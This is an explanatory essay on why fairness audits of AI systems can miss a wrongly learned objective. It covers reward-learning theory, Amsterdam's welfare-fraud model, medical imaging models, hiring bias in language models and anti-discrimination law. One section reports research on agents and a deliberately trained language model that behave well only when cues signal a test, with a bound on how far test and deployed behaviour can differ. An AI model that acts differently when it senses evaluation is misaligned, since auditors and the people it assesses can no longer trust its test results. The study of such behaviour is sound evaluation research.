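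More data would not remove the difficulty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between rewards remain hidden even with infinite data. Some are harmless. One reward can be turned into another by the formula

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount on future rewards, and Φ is a number attached to each situation. This is like paying a courier a bonus for getting closer to the destination and charging the same amount for moving away. The bonuses and charges cancel out, so the best route is the same with either reward, in any city.

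Other differences between objectives stay hidden only while circumstances remain the same. Suppose a recruitment system chooses between a job board, which always fills a vacancy, and an agency, which fills 80% of vacancies. Half of the recruits from each source live near the office. One objective gives 10 points for any filled vacancy, and another gives 20 points only if the recruit lives nearby. Under either objective, the job board is worth 10 points on average and the agency 8, so the system always chooses the job board.

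The company then opens an office in a town where only 10% of the job board's recruits live nearby, but still half of the agency's. The objective that rewards any filled vacancy still gives the job board 10 points and the agency 8, while the objective that rewards nearby recruits now gives the job board 2 points and the agency 8. A system with the second objective switches to the agency, leaves a fifth of the vacancies unfilled and may also disadvantage an ethnic group if neighbourhoods are segregated. Nobody could have worked out which objective the system had by observing it at the old office, however many observations they made.

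Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in one environment can leave the reward essentially undetermined for another environment where the same actions have different consequences. The result assumes that rewards can depend on what an action leads to, as they do in the recruitment example.

Watching a system in several environments can narrow down which objectives could explain its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, if a system keeps a certain amount of randomness in its choices, observing it under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This is a reason to vary test conditions instead of collecting more cases of the same kind.

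These theorems apply less directly to ordinary hiring software, because they describe idealised systems that choose actions to maximise a reward. A model that ranks CVs may have no single reward that explains all its decisions. The theorems are still relevant, because an auditor with a sample of such a model's decisions has much less information than they assume.

### Three ways to pass

A system with a wrong objective can pass a test in at least three ways, and testing more cases of the same kind does not reliably expose any of them.

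**The test left out the condition that triggers the bad behavior.** System B would have rejected an applicant with a gap, but it passed because the auditor included none. It did not change its behavior for the test. An auditor can fix this by adding the missing condition, but only if someone identifies it.

**The system behaves differently when tested.** Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with three simulated agents that have to reach a goal without stepping in lava. All three pass a test of 1,000 layouts in which the bridge always has guardrails, but in use the bridge has them only half the time. The robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. The fragile one has learned to follow the guardrails and fails when they are missing. The third agent's objective also includes taking as few steps as possible, so it uses the safe path where there are many guardrails and a risky short cut elsewhere.

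The fragile agent has in effect overlooked the lava, while the agent that takes short cuts uses the guardrails to decide which aim to pursue. Their test results are the same, but the difference affects what a developer should do next. Retraining on varied layouts may help with the fragile agent. An agent that responds to signs of a test may pass the new layouts too if they contain other such signs.

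Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, the experiment is evidence that ordinary training methods can produce such a system, but not that they often do.

A system cannot behave differently in a test if nothing available to it distinguishes the test from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit:

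V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the most that the probability of any action can differ between testing and use, and I is how much information the system's inputs contain about whether it is being tested or used. If testing and use are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the inputs contain no clue, to about 0.69, when the system can always tell. Even when I is 0.01, the limit on V is about 0.14, so a hiring system's selection rate could differ by up to 14 percentage points between testing and use. An auditor who uses invented CVs would therefore have to make them very realistic to rule out a large difference.

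**The system has not yet been able to act on its objective.** Suppose a recruitment system's objective is to fill vacancies as cheaply as possible, but it can only rank people who have already applied. An auditor tests the rankings under realistic conditions and finds no disparity. The company later lets the system decide who sees its job advertisements. If young men are the cheapest audience to reach, the system may show the advertisements mainly to them.

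A system whose objective would lead it to discriminate can pass a test because it lacks the means to do so. This can happen even if the test covers every condition of use at the time and the system does not recognise it as a test. Skalse and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which optimal behaviour reveals very little about the reward in situations that the system never enters. A new test is needed when the system's powers change, even if the model does not.

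### Does an objective matter if it never changes an output?

One can object that an objective harms people only through the decisions it leads to. If two systems would make the same decision about every applicant they will ever assess, no applicant is worse off with one than with the other. A regulator who insisted on finding out the "real" objective would be spending money on a distinction that has no consequences.

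This is a good argument, and Skalse and colleagues make a formal version of it. They say that an ambiguous reward is not a problem if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcomes in the intended application. The courier's two rewards meet this condition, and so do Systems A and B for an employer whose applicants never have long career gaps. That employer has no practical reason to prefer one system to the other.

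But the argument holds only if the outputs are the same in all conditions of use, and a passed test establishes this only for the tested conditions. An auditor can test every possible input to a very simple system, such as a rule that uses three yes-or-no answers and so has only eight possible inputs. A rule that uses 40 has about 1.1 trillion, and a CV contains far more information than 40 yes-or-no answers.

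An auditor may be able to rule out some differences without testing every input. If a system receives no employment dates and nothing else that indicates a career gap, it cannot reject people for having one. The auditor would know this from the system's inputs, not its test results. An employer could also count the career gaps in its past applications to find out whether Systems A and B would have made the same decisions, but only if somebody had thought to ask about gaps.

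## What happens to systems that passed a fairness test when conditions change?

Systems A and B are hypothetical, but several real systems have also passed a fairness test and then produced unequal results in a new setting. A welfare model in Amsterdam is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model's results from before and after a trial on real applicants.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

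In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. People under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or receive an unannounced visit at home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more applications with real errors. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city also tried to avoid proxies for these, such as postcodes.

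The model was trained to predict a label, "investigation worthy", based on past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical analysis behind the joint report, the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The city also had to choose a measure of fairness, and who was worse off under the original model depended on the measure used.

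| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would fall equally on each group. It then ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had specialists re-examine them, without consequences for the applicants. The model failed this test. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

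The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, each group has the equivalent of 50 labelled cases. The developer weights the cases without the label the other way, at 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. The model is still trained to predict the same label, but features common among non-Western applicants become weaker evidence for it.

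In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, but the city had not checked for it. In 2023 the city began a pilot in which the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications.

This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the original model. The model also flagged more people for investigation, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating.

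Chance may explain some of the reversal. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike.

Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra investigations more easily than the reversal. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model's threshold was probably too low for ordinary applications. The reversal may have occurred because the new weights overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023. Investigators may also have judged cases differently, which matters because a flag counts as wrong only if they find nothing worth investigating. Neither explanation involves a change in the model's objective.

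Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Members of the project team had wanted about another year to refine the model, but the project manager accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed such bias. Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers, who were also biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

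An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected in March 2022 that using the algorithm at all was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No bias test could address this objection, but a court would consider an argument like it at the justification stage.

The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. After an edit in September 2025, the entry still included the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That result came from a test before the pilot, and the entry leaves out what happened afterwards.

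Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, this is more evidence than exists for most such systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of its decisions, reports that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector AI are comparatively few.

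### From one hospital to another

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem when they trained models on chest X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from others. One model, trained on images from Stanford, California, judged whether an X-ray showed no disease. On Stanford images, it wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points that was not statistically significant. On images from Boston, this error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford, which left the women's rate 3.2 points above the men's.

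Yang and colleagues also trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, many of them with methods designed to make results fairer. Some of these methods worked well on other Boston patients. They then compared each model's fairness in Boston with its fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic such as age. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three others, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably, so a hospital that checks only whether an imported model is still accurate could easily miss a new gap between groups.

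Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) report in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* that whether a fairness correction carries over depends on how the new setting differs from the old one. A second hospital might have older patients, a different scanner, or doctors who diagnose the same image differently. A method that corrects for the patients' ages would not correct for the scanner. They also found that real settings can differ in several ways at once, which is more complex than researchers often assume.

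Despite these findings, testing in a second setting is still not routine. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that identifies standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model on data from a centre that had not supplied training data. Eleven compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five percentage points. None of the 78 set a fairness threshold in advance.

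### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Conditions can change for a language model even without a new hospital or a new group of applicants, because the user's instructions are part of the input. Researchers usually test these models for hiring bias with pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the difference in how models treated the two CVs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this instruction still worked when the prompt was more like a real employer's.

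Karvonen and Marks used about 110 real CVs from information technology workers and four anti-bias instructions. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models, including four smaller ones that anyone can download and inspect. In the simple test, the gap in interview rates was close to zero for the commercial models and under about 2 percentage points for the others. They then added a company's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

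With these additions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small, one of the downloadable models, grew from 2 points to 11. If an employer's model accepted 40% of candidates on average, an 11-point gap would mean accepting 34.5% of white and 45.5% of Black candidates with the same CVs. The impact ratio would be 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

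The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With Meta's company description, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to explain their reasoning first removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size.

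Someone reading only one of the models' explanations would have had little reason to suspect that the candidate's name mattered. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's name and pronouns changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her military IT skills were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was in government and the military.

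A simple prompt may also look more like a test than a detailed one. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Karvonen and Marks did not examine whether such detection caused the hiring gaps, and the extra details may have changed the decisions for another reason.

The experiment was still simpler than real recruitment. It had no detailed job descriptions, compared only Black with white and male with female candidates, and involved no employer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different gaps or none. But the result is a clear warning about the simple test, because the same models passed it with the same CVs and anti-bias instructions.

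### Correcting the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of steps called layers. They gave the model examples that differed in the race of the person described, and calculated the average difference between the resulting numbers at each layer. This gave them a direction that roughly corresponds to race, and they found one for gender in the same way.

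While the model read a CV, they measured how far its numbers lay along each direction and moved them to a neutral midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along u, and b is the midpoint. If the average position is 3 for white names and 1 for Black names, then b is 2, and the formula moves every candidate's position to 2. The correction leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer and for every piece of text.

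The researchers could apply this correction only to the four downloadable models, because it needs access to a model's internal numbers. In all the settings they tried, the gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The correction also worked when they replaced the names with membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. They had found the directions using different, artificial examples, so this result is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it in their decisions.

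After the correction, scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. Acceptance rates changed more in some cases, with Gemma-3 12B's rising from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to removing the bias. But closing an 11-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower acceptance rate would add only 5.5 points to the overall rate, so the correction seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

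An employer would therefore have to test the corrected model again. The correction would also mostly leave other faults in place, such as a learned preference for signs of sports club membership.

### Equal approvals in mortgage applications

A model can also retain internal differences between groups when its decisions are equal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied this with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The researchers asked Gemma-3 12B, one of the models in the hiring study, to approve or deny each application.

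The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. It treated the two applications differently in only 22 pairs, approving just the one with the white-associated name in 12 and just the one with the Black-associated name in 10. The model would have passed an outcome test, and its decisions also depended on credit scores in the expected way.

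Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's internal numbers for the two applications in each pair. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 units just before the last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. But the difference was only about 1% of the size of the model's full set of numbers, both halfway through the layers and near the end.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal numbers. For 32 approved applications with white-associated names, they shifted those numbers towards the pattern for Black-associated names. At the strongest setting, in certain middle layers, the model denied almost all of these applications. Shifting the numbers the other way for approved applications with Black-associated names changed few decisions, and neither shift turned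 many denials into approvals.

This is a large artificial push: forty times a difference of 1% is about 40% of the size of the model's own numbers. But size alone does not explain the denials, because an equally large push in the opposite direction had little effect. As a further check, the researchers paired names associated with the same race. The differences between these names were much less effective at reversing decisions, but they were also smaller, so multiplying them by the same factor produced a weaker push.

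Qwen2.5 also approved the two groups equally and had a growing internal difference, but its decisions were easiest to reverse for applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of Gemma. With Llama-3.1, the push produced no reliable reversals because the model often stopped giving a valid answer. An auditor who had studied only Gemma therefore could not have reliably predicted which applicants were at risk with Qwen2.5.

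The researchers also tried to trace the difference to particular features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into many smaller parts that people can sometimes interpret. The parts that differed most between the paired applications had no recognisable connection with race. Information about race may be spread over many parts, or the tool may have had too few parts to separate it out. The researchers could change decisions using the overall difference, but they could not say what it consisted of.

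The experiment supports the claim that Gemma kept an association between race and mortgage decisions while treating the two groups equally, but not the stronger claim that Gemma had the *goal* of denying mortgages to Black applicants. A model that reads names usually represents different names with different internal numbers, and it can have an association that plays little part in its decisions. The approval rates were almost identical in ordinary use, where nothing multiplies the difference by 40. Multiplying it shows what the model would do with a much stronger signal, but not that the signal would ever become that strong by itself.

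### Do internal associations predict unequal results?

The X-ray study gave some reason to think that auditors could use a model's internal associations to predict whether it will become unfair in new conditions. Yang and colleagues measured how easily they could predict a patient's age, sex or race from each model's internal numbers. Models for which this was easier tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples the researchers highlight. Models with less demographic information were also often the fairest at new hospitals.

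*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026), a later study, did not find the same pattern. It compared several ways of adapting one general-purpose model to diagnose disease. The model's early layers contained the least information about race, yet diagnoses based on them had the largest gaps between groups. The studies used different models and methods, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that the amount of demographic information in a model is an unreliable guide to its fairness.

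Karvonen and Marks looked for a more specific warning sign in their hiring models. While the models still passed the simple test, the researchers measured how strongly internal features related to race or gender influenced each yes-or-no answer. Models where these features had more influence seemed to develop larger gaps once the researchers added company details. But there were only a few models and many ways to do the analysis, so the pattern could be due to chance. When the researchers used the same approach to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

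## Do legal tests of justification or intent reach a system's objective?

Courts can make a firm explain why it uses a model and can ask whether anyone meant to discriminate, which gives them evidence that an auditor will not find in a table of outputs. Because both questions are about purposes, either might expose a wrong objective behind acceptable figures. But a claimant who cannot show a disparity rarely reaches the first question, and the second is about what people intended, not what a model learned.

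### What does a firm have to justify?

An American employer at the justification stage must show that its practice is job related. When the practice is a model, the employer might have to defend the training target, for instance by showing that supervisors' ratings reflect good police work. Or it might only have to show that the model predicts those ratings well, which is much easier because developers train models to predict accurately. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that courts might accept predictive accuracy as business necessity, which would give employers a defence for almost any working model.

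Two Supreme Court decisions support different answers. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court rejected the study, partly because the supervisors had used a vague standard and nobody could tell what they had been judging. Those rankings had the same role as a training target does now, and the Court wanted to know what they measured. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court found it sufficient that scores on Test 21 predicted results in the police training course, whether or not they predicted performance as a police officer. A developer could cite that decision to defend a convenient target.

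European courts can consider a system's objective more naturally, because they ask whether the means suit the aim. A target that measures the wrong thing is an unsuitable means, just as a height rule was an unsuitable way to find strong recruits in *Kalliri*.

### Inspecting a written objective

People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claimant has an easier task when an algorithm makes the decision. The paper calls the program that scores applicants the "screener" and the program that builds it from past data the "trainer". Someone has to tell the trainer which outcome to predict, so a lawyer can look up that outcome instead of inferring it from years of hiring decisions.

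The choice of outcome can change who gets the job. In one of their examples, some police officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the developer picks arrests as the outcome, the screener will favor the first kind. A firm could also pick an outcome in order to discriminate. It might train its model to predict punctual attendance because it expects women to score worse, then tell the court that it values punctuality most. Its own performance reviews and promotions may show that it never cared much about punctuality.

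Kleinberg and colleagues propose that experts divide a disparity into parts that come from the choice of outcome, the inputs and the training procedure, including the data. The rest reflects differences between the groups that exist outside the decision process. Claimants could compare the disparity with the one that another available outcome would have produced, which is essentially what the researchers did with the hospital software. Experts could also retrain the screener on the same data. If the new version is much more accurate, the firm may have tampered with its screener or built it carelessly.

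All this depends on firms keeping their training data and models, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. They deliberately leave open whether the law requires a firm to choose an appropriate outcome to predict. If it does not, the written objective is easy to inspect but of little use to a claimant.

A larger difficulty is that Kleinberg and colleagues treat the screener as the mechanical result of the developer's choices, with "no ulterior motives or hidden agenda". A model can have a wrong objective without a motive. The police-school model that came to rank candidates by signs of sports club membership was trained on an openly stated target. Experts who repeated the training would get about the same accuracy and have no reason to suspect a problem. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such models are useful only if new cases arise in the same way as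 the training cases. They also point out that anyone with access to the screener can test it on invented applicants. Such a test would reveal the preference for club members only if someone thought to vary club membership.

Their argument is weaker still for the language models that some employers use to screen CVs. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that score well with human raters or other models. Neither target measures performance in a particular job. The employer's prompt is the nearest thing to a written hiring objective, and Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions in a prompt stopped working when they added realistic details.

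### Proving that a better model exists

Even if an employer justifies its model, a claimant in the United States can win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A fairer model with about the same accuracy often does exist, but few rejected applicants can afford to train an alternative to a large commercial model, and the employer will usually claim that its data and model are trade secrets.

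Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose that claimants prove that a fairer model exists without building it. They measure performance by loss (L), a standard score for a model's prediction errors that is lower for better models. They measure disparity by the gap (Δ) between two groups' average predicted chance of a favourable outcome. An alternative counts if

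L(alternative) ≤ L(contested model) and Δ(alternative) < Δ(contested model) − δ

where δ is the improvement the claimant wants to prove. Suppose that an employer's model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 15 percentage points, and that the fairest possible model of the same size and loss has a gap of 6 points. The claimant can then prove any improvement of less than 9 points.

To find the fairest possible model, one could train many large models and plot the lowest loss at each size of gap. Along this curve, called the Pareto frontier, nobody can reduce the gap without increasing the loss. Cen and colleagues derived a formula that approximates the curve. A claimant trains as few as seven small models, penalising each by a different amount for its gap, and fits the formula to the results. Only one term in the formula depends on the size of the model and its training data, and earlier research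 indicates how that term shrinks as they grow. The claimant can therefore estimate the curve for large models without training any.

The defendant would have to provide a small sample of its training data, the approximate size of its model and the amount of data it used, which is much less than claimants have asked for in past cases. However, the method is not yet ready for use in court. The proof relies on simplified assumptions about how group membership affects outcomes, and Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data. They do not know whether courts would accept an estimated curve as proof, but think it could at least support a request for access to the model.

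The claimant also has to measure any loss in performance against the defendant's own training target, because the parties have normally settled what counts as good performance by this stage. This seriously restricts the claimant when the target itself is the problem. In the hospital study, the model trained to predict chronic conditions selected far more Black patients than the model trained to predict cost, but its top group accounted for a smaller share of costs. The hospital could therefore have rejected the fairer model as an alternative because it was worse at predicting cost.

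### How lenders look for alternatives

American lenders have searched for less discriminatory models for years, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act cover their decisions. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how these searches work. Every regulated institution they heard about had a team responsible for them.

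The teams first review a model's inputs, remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and ask whether the remaining inputs have an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. For the riskiest models, they also measure disparities. One lender compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past rates, and considered the disparity justified if they matched. Barocas and Selbst had feared that accurate prediction would be accepted as a justification in this way.

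If a model fails, most teams remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. Several interviewees thought this method too crude for modern models. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance.

Other lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who would reject alternatives that scored 0.48 or 0.49 on a common measure because the original scored 0.50. The interviewee said some firms let a model get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives make the final decision, and company policy can allow them to reject a fairer model and take the legal risk.

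Lenders do this work mainly because federal examiners inspect them regularly, whether or not anyone has complained. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models at all. But examiners also expect paperwork, and some teams spend their effort on defending a disparity instead of reducing it. The interviews may make the practice look better than it is, since people tend to describe their own work favourably and no small lenders were included. The government has also weakened the system since the interviews took place. According to Black and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although courts have consistently found that the Act itself covers it.

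None of these steps tests whether default is the right thing to predict. Default is easier to defend as a target than a supervisor's opinion, but it isn't neutral, because a lender that charges one group higher interest makes that group's loans harder to repay.

### Is the law inadequate, or only short of information?

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for the human decision-makers it was written for. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), female employees failed to bring a joint case because thousands of managers had each made decisions in their own way, leaving no single practice to challenge. An algorithm is a single practice, and in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described a company's AI screening system as a "unified policy" and in 2025 gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

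Kim and Eisler also say that algorithms are consistent and "motivationally flat", and that they can be rerun under controlled conditions. A manager's decision can combine prejudice, office politics and tiredness, whereas a model applies one fixed process to its inputs. A claimant can measure the results without understanding that process. If the employer cannot explain the process either, Kim and Eisler expect the employer to have more trouble showing that the model is job related.

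A court can test a model more easily than it can test a manager. But the claim that a model's results form a stable pattern is too strong for language models, because Karvonen and Marks found that the gap between groups can change with the prompt. A court would therefore have to decide which prompts and applicants to include in the test before it could measure a disparity.

Kim and Eisler believe cases are rare because applicants see only their own result and often do not know that an algorithm was involved. They recommend letting testers who send fictitious applications sue, requiring firms to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to demand aggregate results. Their model for the reports is the workforce data that employers file with the EEOC, which the agency now plans to stop collecting. These reforms would help people discover disparities, but would reveal little about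 an objective that had not yet produced one, because regulators would get results and not source code.

### A wrong in itself, or a sign of hidden intent?

How much a firm has to justify also depends on why the law forbids disparate impact. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two possible reasons. The first is that an unjustified practice that holds back a disadvantaged group is wrong regardless of intent. The second is that the disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination. If an employer has no good reason for a practice that excludes women, a court may suspect that the employer adopted it to exclude them.

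The Trump administration adopted the second answer in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the 9 June opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional. The Office, which advises the executive branch on law, reasons that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start to hire by race, and that the government may not pressure them to do so. To avoid this conflict with the Constitution, it reads Title VII as forbidding only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

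The Office derives three conditions from this reading. The claimant must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. The employer then need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The claimant must then identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost, and loses if its equal effectiveness is reasonably debatable. In hiring, this last condition would protect modellers who refuse to give up even 0.01 on a performance measure.

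The opinion treats aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job related, although the Supreme Court rejected both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The Office explains that decision by pointing to the serious risk that Duke Power had discriminated on purpose. But the Court left in place the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that likely intent is essential.

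Under the Guidelines, an employer that validates a test by correlation must fully describe the criteria it used and how it observed, recorded and evaluated them. If the employer uses a model, this comes close to a duty to document the training target. In its opinion, the Office gives this requirement as an example of the Guidelines' excessive detail.

### Whom the opinion binds, and the replies to it

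The opinion is addressed to the chair of the EEOC. Executive agencies follow the Office's opinions by convention, but courts do not have to. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule the opinion. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. The collective action against Workday alleges age discrimination, so an agency can follow the opinion and still take a different view of claims like that one.

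There are good replies to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on its own terms. When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it instructed courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. Yet the Office cites *Wards Cove* for its rule that an alternative must be equally effective. The rule does appear in a 1988 Supreme Court opinion, but only four justices joined that part of it.

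The low bar for employers also makes disparate impact a poor way to detect hidden intent. The firm that chose punctuality as its training target in order to exclude women has a plausible business purpose, and so will other employers who discriminate carefully. A court that looked no further than that purpose would miss the kind of case the Office wants the law to catch.

When a model has learned the wrong objective, the outcome of a case can depend on whether disparate impact is a wrong in itself or only evidence of intent. Under the first reading, the employer must justify a disparity even if it arose from something the model learned by accident, while under the second, the accident is an innocent explanation.

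Several states have kept or strengthened the first reading. New York amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to confirm that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect, even without intent. That same month, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. All three states acted before the opinion, but New York and New Jersey acted after an April 2025 executive order turned federal policy against disparate impact. The Justice Department describes the opinion as helping to implement that order. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds states, so employers may try the same argument against state laws.

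### Texas and the order on neutral AI

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to demonstrate that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before he can sue.

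The attorney general may also require a company under investigation to describe the system's purpose, its training data and the metrics used to evaluate it. An intent law can therefore produce more information about a training target than New York City's bias audits do. But the attorney general would use that information to determine what the developer intended, and a developer can truthfully describe its purpose without knowing what its system learned.

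President Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchases of large language models, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has similar wording. Under its principle of "ideological neutrality", developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A political slant that a model picked up from its training text would not breach this sentence, because nobody encoded it on purpose. But the preceding sentence requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, with no mention of intent. An agency could therefore read the principle as a test of either outputs or motives.

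The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), specifications and evaluations. These describe what the developer wanted and how the model did in tests. The order is about political opinions rather than protected characteristics, but its drafters, like the Texas legislature, wanted to regulate a model's tendencies and instead wrote a rule about its developer.

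### Whose intent counts?

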